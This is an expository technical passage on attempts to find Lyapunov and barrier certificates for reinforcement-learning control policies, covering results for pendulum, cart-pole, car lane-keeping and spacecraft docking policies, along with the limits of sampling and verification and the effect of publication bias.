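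The way the search fails suggests what to change next. If trajectories from the counterexamples escape or reach a confirmed cycle, the engineer has to shrink the region. If they converge, it is more promising to use a richer class of candidate functions or to require a decrease only over several steps. If the inequalities at the samples contradict each other, the engineer also needs a richer class or a smaller region. After a timeout, more time or a separate proof near the goal may be enough.

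### Why simulations cannot prove stability

Simulations cover finitely many starting states for a limited time, so they don't show what happens from other starting states or after the run ends. A run that ends 0.001 from the goal may still be approaching it or may have stopped short of it. Even convergence from every state would not prove stability. The rod in the first section, for example, falls at the slightest tilt before swinging back to the top.

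A calculation that follows whole sets of states can prove convergence. Sontag's procedure does this for the clipped system by tracking every state in the box at once. The idea also applies to other policies if the engineer has already certified a small set around the goal. If every trajectory from a larger region provably enters that set within, say, 50 steps, then the larger region belongs to the region of attraction, even if no V is available for it.

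By contrast, a single trajectory can disprove convergence. Asymptotic stability on a region requires every state in it to converge, so one confirmed cycle rules out a certificate for any set that contains one of the cycle's states. If a trajectory appears to escape, a proof is needed that it never returns. For the loop with the steep outer pieces, |x| − 1.25 triples at every step once |x| exceeds 1.25, so the state cannot return. If a trajectory neither repeats nor escapes, a verifier may still be able to disprove convergence by proving that the loop never leaves some closed set that excludes the goal.

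A trajectory that does not converge to the goal rules out convergence from its starting state, but the goal can still be stable for states closer to it. The goal is unstable only if trajectories that start arbitrarily close to it move away.

The table gives the verdict for each combination of observations. "Confirmed" means that the engineer has a proof, not only a simulation.

| Observation | Verdict | What remains possible |
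|---|---|---|
| The goal lies inside one piece and has an eigenvalue of absolute value above 1 | Unstable | A guarantee for a neighbourhood of the goal |
| The policy moves the system away from the goal, or confirmed cycles exist arbitrarily close to it, and a verifier proves an ultimate bound | Stable to a neighbourhood only | A certificate centred on the resting point or cycle, if it attracts nearby states |
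| The goal is locally stable, with a confirmed cycle or escape elsewhere in the region | Stable near the goal, but not on the whole region | A certificate for a smaller region |
| One class contains no certificate, but a richer class or a calculation with sets proves convergence | Stable, with too poor a class | A certificate in the original class for a smaller region |
| One class contains no certificate, and all simulations converge | Undecided, though the class may be too poor | Stability or instability |
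| The verifier runs out of time, and all simulations converge | Undecided | A valid candidate that needs tighter bounds or more time |
| Simulations seem to oscillate, but no exact calculation confirms a cycle | Undecided | Slow convergence, rounding error, a longer cycle or chaotic motion |
| V falls outside a ball around the goal and a verifier proves an ultimate bound, but nobody has tested the goal itself | Stable to a neighbourhood, with convergence to the goal undecided | A separate local proof inside the ball |

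## What happened when researchers tried to certify fixed policies?

Few papers on learned controllers measure how often the search for a stability certificate fails, though they often begin by stating that certificates are hard to find. To test this directly, researchers take a policy trained by reinforcement learning, keep its weights fixed and report whether they found a certificate. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests as a baseline for their method and found a Lyapunov function for one of three systems. Chang and Gao found no usable certificate for an ordinary pendulum policy. But Lechner and colleagues proved stability for fixed policies in two noisy systems, and Long and colleagues fitted certificates to five policies without finding a violation in large samples.

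Chen et al. and Schwan et al. also proved results about trained networks, but those networks had learned to imitate model predictive control.

### A search after every round of training

Wang and colleagues used SVG (stochastic value gradient) as their baseline. This algorithm differentiates through a model of the system to compute how the policy's weights affect the total reward, and it learns unknown parameters of the model during training. After each round of training, the researchers searched for a polynomial certificate of degree up to 6. Their own method trains the policy and the certificate together.

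For two of the systems, the researchers also wanted a barrier function, which proves that the system never enters an unsafe set. A barrier function B is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and its rate of change never exceeds λB for some constant λ. B therefore stays at or below zero along every trajectory from a starting state, so the trajectory can't reach an unsafe state.

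| System | State variables | Certificate | Training first, then searching | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small polynomial system | 2 | Barrier | None exists, because the policy is unsafe | Degree 2 |
| Pendulum | 2 | Lyapunov | None found | Degree 2 |
| Lane keeping for a car | 4 | Lyapunov | Degree 2 | Degree 2 |
| Lane keeping for a car | 4 | Barrier | None found | Degree 4 or 6 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | Lyapunov | None found | Degree 2 |

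In the small polynomial system, the trained policy steered the state into the unsafe set, so the missing certificate reflects a real fault in the policy. Where the table lists "none found", the policy may still have been safe or stable.

Theory predicts the one success, the car, because its model and policy are both linear, and a stable linear loop always has a quadratic Lyapunov function.

Kinks can't explain the failures, because every policy is a weighted sum of smooth terms, such as powers of the state variables. An offset might explain the pendulum failure. The pendulum's policy includes terms in sin φ and cos φ, where φ is the angle from the goal. A term proportional to cos φ adds a nonzero torque at the goal, since cos 0 = 1. Unless another term cancels this torque, the rod moves away from the goal and no certificate exists there. The paper doesn't give the policy's output at the goal.

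The fixed region on which the search had to succeed may also have been too large. For attitude control, it was a ball of radius 2. If the eigenvalues at the goal show that the goal is stable, some quadratic Lyapunov function certifies a smaller region, but Wang and colleagues report no search on a smaller one.

Both searches also relied on methods that cannot verify every non-negative polynomial. One used sum-of-squares programming. The other used linear programming, which proves that a polynomial is non-negative on a region by writing it as a sum of products of the region's defining inequalities, with non-negative weights. In a separate timing test on the attitude system, the sum-of-squares search ran out of time at degrees 5 and 6, and only the linear program finished.

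Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the separation of training from verification, because a failed search then does nothing to improve the policy. This explains the advantage of joint training, but not which property of the SVG policies made the search fail. Wang and colleagues searched throughout training, so each failure covers a whole sequence of policies. However, successive policies in a run resemble each other, and the paper gives only one outcome per system.

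### What the joint method changes, and a gap in its conditions

The joint method measures how far a policy is from having a certificate. It computes the smallest slack c for which every equation in the certificate search holds to within c. When c is zero, the search has found a certificate. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the derivative of c with respect to the policy's weights to adjust the policy.

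In the continuous-time system dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = θx and V(x) = x², V changes at the rate 2(1 + θ)x², so the slack is 2(1 + θ) while θ is above −1. Lowering θ to −1 reduces the slack to zero, but the loop is then dx/dt = 0, so the state never moves. The state converges only if the reward pushes θ below −1.

The slack reaches zero too early because the printed definition requires only that V is never negative and never rises. Any nonnegative constant, including V = 0, meets both conditions for every policy. The sum-of-squares conditions allow these functions too. An intermediate version of the linear conditions uses strict inequalities, but no function can satisfy them at the goal, where the rate of change of V is zero. The paper's final optimisation problem for the linear version drops the strict inequalities and allows V = 0 again.

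The Lyapunov search as printed could never fail, yet it failed for two systems, so the program that produced the results must have included a further condition that is missing from the paper. It is therefore unclear which condition the SVG policies could not meet, or how strong the successful certificates are.

There is also a problem with the pendulum's equation. As printed, gravity pulls the rod towards φ = 0, which describes a hanging pendulum, although the paper calls it inverted. If the motor did nothing, the mechanical energy

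ω²/2 + (g/2)(sin²φ + (1 − cos φ)²),

where ω is the angular velocity, would fall at the rate 0.1ω² because of friction. This function is quadratic in the variables that the search uses, so a policy that does nothing would pass the printed conditions. The sign of the gravity term is probably a misprint. If it is correct, training turned a system with a simple certificate into one for which the search found none.

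### Four candidates on the same pendulum task

Chang and Gao compared four Lyapunov candidates on a standard pendulum task. They divided the plane of angles and angular velocities into cells and checked at the centre of each cell whether the candidate's value fell fast enough. They wanted to satisfy the almost Lyapunov conditions, which allow small, isolated patches of violation.

Two of the three policies were trained with algorithms that use a Lyapunov critic, a network that serves as V during training and discourages actions that raise V. The third was trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that has no Lyapunov critic.

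| Policy | Candidate | Where V failed to fall fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lyapunov critic | The critic | At a few scattered states near the centre of the chosen sublevel set |
| The same policy | A quadratic for the linearised pendulum | At too many states for the almost Lyapunov conditions |
| Lyapunov actor-critic, an earlier method | Its own critic | At sparse states, more of them close to the goal |
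| PPO alone | A function fitted to the policy | At many more states, so that no region passed |

The first two rows concern the same closed loop. The quadratic fails on it while a neural candidate nearly succeeds, so the policy can't be the cause of the quadratic's failure. Chang and Gao similarly suggest that a better candidate may exist for the Lyapunov actor-critic, because its policy stabilised the pendulum in every trajectory they sampled.

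Only the PPO policy in the last row had ordinary training, and Chang and Gao attribute its failure to the missing critic. Yet in their plots, this policy also brings the rod upright, though the rod first falls through the bottom position.

V must keep decreasing along such a trajectory, so it must be higher at the rod's starting tilt than at the bottom, which the rod passes later. A bowl-shaped V centred on the upright position is highest at the bottom, so it fails as a certificate even if the policy always succeeds. The experiment therefore shows that one fitted candidate failed, but it doesn't show that the PPO policy is unstable.

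In a car-steering task, too, all the algorithms learned to follow the training path, but the candidate Lyapunov function from the Lyapunov actor-critic did not satisfy the almost Lyapunov conditions. The positive results are also limited because they rely on sampled cells and on the version of the theorem that leaves out the condition about standing still.

### Proofs for fixed policies in noisy systems

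Lechner and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate. They tested the method on neural policies for two reinforcement learning tasks with random disturbances, and reported a formally verified certificate for both. A learned policy therefore doesn't have to be retrained to be certified.

Lechner and colleagues used a ranking supermartingale as their certificate. Its value must decrease on average whenever the system is outside a target set, so a verifier has to bound an average over all possible disturbances. Random sampling can only estimate this average, so they developed a way to compute guaranteed bounds on a neural network's expected output.

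Such a bound can be computed by hand for the earlier loop x+ = 0.5x + w, with w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 and V(x) = |x|. From x = 1, the next state lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the exact average of V is 0.5. Dividing the noise into two equal cells and taking the highest V in each gives an upper bound of (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. With ten cells, the bound is 0.51. Either bound proves that V falls from 1 by at least 0.45 on average.

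The certificate also only has to decrease outside the target set, so the search avoids the region close to the goal, where it is most difficult. V does not have to be zero inside the set either, a requirement that Lechner and colleagues say would be quite restrictive for a neural network.

The proof guarantees only that the system reaches the target set and stays there, and staying depends on the assumption that the system can't leave the set. Lechner and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that systems usually change slowly near their stable points. An engineer with a fixed policy should still check the assumption separately.

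### Certificates built from the value function

The broadest positive result for ordinary reinforcement learning policies comes from Long and colleagues. They used PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, which plans actions with a learned model, on two tasks: swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor, and swinging up a pole on a cart. For each policy, they built a candidate from the value function J that the algorithm had already learned:

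V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |r(x) − r(0)| + 0.01|x|².

Here r is a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons that corrects the value function. This form is always zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, so the learner only has to satisfy the decrease condition. Training on one graphics card took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and 4 hours for the cart and pole.

To satisfy the multi-step condition with a margin, V's weighted average over the next 15 steps, or 20 for the cart and pole, had to be at least 2 per cent below its current value. A second network chose the weights separately at each state.

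With this freedom, suitable weights exist whenever V drops by more than 2 per cent at some moment within the horizon. The weights must average 1, so the weighted average can't be lower than the smallest future value, but it can come as close to that value as desired if nearly all the weight falls on it. V can rise at all the other moments, which suits a policy that has to swing the rod back and forth.

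Long and colleagues found no violation in 10,000 sampled states of the pendulum or a million of the cart and pole. They sampled from the full state space, whereas formal proofs for pendulums with weak motors had covered only small regions near the upright position. The value function therefore appears to be a good starting point for a certificate.

The researchers did not report searching for ordinary one-step Lyapunov functions for these policies, so the experiment doesn't show that such functions would have been harder to find. That difficulty is still the reason they give for using the multi-step condition.

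### How much the samples leave unchecked

If a share p of the state space violates the condition, n independent uniform samples all miss that share with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The bound is the earlier figure of 0.03 per cent for the pendulum, and 0.0003 per cent for the cart and pole.

The larger sample makes the second bound a hundred times smaller, but the undetected region could still be wider in every direction because the cart and pole have four state variables instead of the pendulum's two. A square that fills 0.03 per cent of the pendulum's state space spans 1.7 per cent of each variable's range, while a four-dimensional box that fills 0.0003 per cent of the cart and pole's state space spans 4.2 per cent. Reducing the region's possible width to 1.7 per cent would take about 33 million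 samples without a violation.

The excluded ball around the goal is also large for the cart and pole. Its radius is 0.5, which corresponds to a tilt of about 28 degrees if the pole's angle is in radians and the other variables are zero. The ball also includes states where the pole is upright but the cart is almost half a metre from its target. Most of the balancing happens inside this ball, so the test mainly covers the swing-up.

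For many pendulum policies, a full proof outside the excluded ball of radius 0.05 is impossible. Suppose the policy is a continuous function of the rod's position, as it is for a network that receives the sine and cosine of the angle, and keeps the rod near upright once it enters the ball. Now suppose the rod starts at rest from each angle between −180 and 180 degrees, and we measure its angle after N steps, counting full turns.

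The final angle is then a continuous function of the starting angle. The two ends of the range are the same physical position, so their final angles differ by 360 degrees. Therefore, for every N, some starting angle in the range leaves the rod hanging straight down after N steps.

If the multi-step condition held everywhere outside the ball, however, every trajectory would reach the ball within some fixed number of steps. V has a maximum on the bounded state space and is at least 0.000025 outside the ball, so it can fall by 2 per cent only a limited number of times before the rod enters the ball. Every rod would then be near upright within the same number of steps, which contradicts the previous paragraph.

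Under these assumptions, some states must violate the condition even though all 10,000 samples passed. They probably lie where the policy switches between swinging the rod left and right, and they may fill a tiny part of the state space. A certificate for almost all states is still possible, but the verifier would have to exclude the violating ones.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that formally verifying such policies together with learned certificates and weights remains computationally difficult, but they used the verifier α,β-CROWN on smaller policies that they trained jointly with V. Each layer of these networks had 8 neurons, the weights in the multi-step condition were fixed, and the horizon was at most three steps. For a pendulum with a strong motor, raising the horizon from one step to three increased the certified area from 43 to 90. The larger set is a proven region of attraction,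 but it covers only 16 per cent of the box, which has an area of 576.

### Failures when the policy may change

Retraining the policy doesn't guarantee a certificate either. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The limit is 0.2 metres per second at the target and slightly higher farther away. They first used PPO to train networks of various sizes and simulated each from 4,000 random positions.

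| Hidden layers | Runs that stayed safe | Runs that docked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 4 neurons | 100% | 10% |
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | 11% | 100% |
| 2 layers of 16 neurons | 30% | 100% |
| 2 layers of 32 neurons | 5% | 100% |
| 2 layers of 64 neurons | 100% | 100% |
| 4 layers of 64 neurons | 100% | 99% |
| 2 layers of 200 neurons | 92% | 100% |

Four of these policies broke the speed limit in some runs, so no search could have certified them as both safe and successful from all the starting positions. Only the policy with two layers of 64 neurons passed every run. At 95 per cent confidence, it could still fail from up to 0.075 per cent of starting positions.

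For the certification experiments, Mandal and colleagues used a smaller network, with two layers of 20 neurons, to keep training and verification manageable. They trained the policy and a reach-while-avoid certificate together, adding counterexamples from the verifier after each round. Because they did not hold the policy fixed, the results measure how hard it is to train a policy and certificate jointly.

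With the plain certificate, only 1 of 25 runs succeeded within the 12-hour limit. There were five runs for each of five square starting regions, which extended from 1 to 5 metres from the target in each direction. The successful run was in the smallest region. The failure of the other 24 runs to find a verified certificate doesn't prove that none existed.

Changing the form of V made a large difference. Mandal and colleagues set V to −10 inside the docking area and to 1.2 in the unsafe set, and let the network determine it everywhere else. A randomly initialised network can give the docking area high values, so V seems to rise when the spacecraft arrives. With the fixed values, arrival always counts as a decrease. All five runs succeeded for the 2-metre region, where the plain certificate had failed every time. Two of five runs succeeded for the 3-metre region, and none did for larger regions.

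Setting the Lyapunov function V by hand in regions where its value is obvious would also work with a fixed policy, because it changes only V. A search that fails with an unrestricted network may therefore succeed with this restriction.

Mandal and colleagues covered larger regions by linking certificates. The first proves that the spacecraft docks if it starts in a small region, the second that it reaches this region from a larger one, and so on. With five certificates, they covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the target in each direction. Each stage had its own controller, but the argument also holds if every stage uses the same one. A series of certificates could therefore cover a single fixed policy, provided that policy works in every stage.

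The proof gives only a weak bound on the docking time. It requires V to fall by at least 0.0000001 per step, so a decrease of 1 could take ten million steps. In the simulations, most of the networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

### Comparing the attempts

The table separates the policies that stayed fixed during the search from those that kept changing. It covers only the stability tests by Wang and colleagues and only the PPO policy that Chang and Gao trained without a critic.

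| Attempt | Policy | Check | Result | Explanation by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, baseline | Smooth formulas, fixed during each search | Convex optimisation | Lyapunov functions for 1 of 3 systems | Failed searches don't guide training |
| Chang and Gao | Neural, trained with PPO, fixed | Sampled cells | No region passed | Training had no Lyapunov critic |
| Lechner and colleagues | Neural, fixed | Formal proof | Success on both noisy tasks | Ranking supermartingales are easier to learn |
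| Long and colleagues | PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, fixed | Random samples | No violations for 5 policies | The value function and multi-step condition make certificates easier to construct |
| Mandal and colleagues, plain certificate | ReLU networks, retrained during the search | Formal proof | 1 of 25 runs succeeded | Certificates are hard to learn and verify for complex systems |

Researchers used different systems and sought different guarantees, so their results can't be combined into a single success rate. For example, a convex program can fail to find a polynomial Lyapunov function that is valid on a whole region, even when the policy would pass a sampled multi-step test.

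### Which results reach publication

The published literature probably overstates how often certification works. If a search for a certificate fails, a researcher can retrain the policy, shrink the region or choose another system, and may leave the failed attempt out of the final paper. Suppose 30 of 100 searches succeed, and researchers publish 80 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. The literature would then contain 24 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of 77 per cent instead of 30.

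Long and colleagues disclose one such omission. They also trained a PPO policy on the cart and pole, but left it out of the certification test because it failed from some starting states. The omission is reasonable because no certificate could have covered the full state space, though one for a smaller region might have been possible. Counting this policy changes the result from five out of five policies to five out of six.

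Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. If 40 per cent of runs succeed, as they did for the spacecraft's 3-metre region, a set of five runs will include at least one success 92 per cent of the time. Mandal and colleagues publish the individual success rates, but their 5.7-hour total for the 11-metre region counts only the fastest run at each stage. Their simulation results for different network sizes are also a selection.

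The published failures have the opposite bias, toward making fixed policies look hard to certify. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed policy with their own joint training method, as did Chang and Gao, so both teams had less reason to improve the search for a certificate for the fixed policy. A smaller region or a more flexible candidate function might have changed the outcome. To estimate fairly how often fixed policies can be certified, researchers would need to choose a set of trained policies before the search begins, give each the same computing time and report every result.
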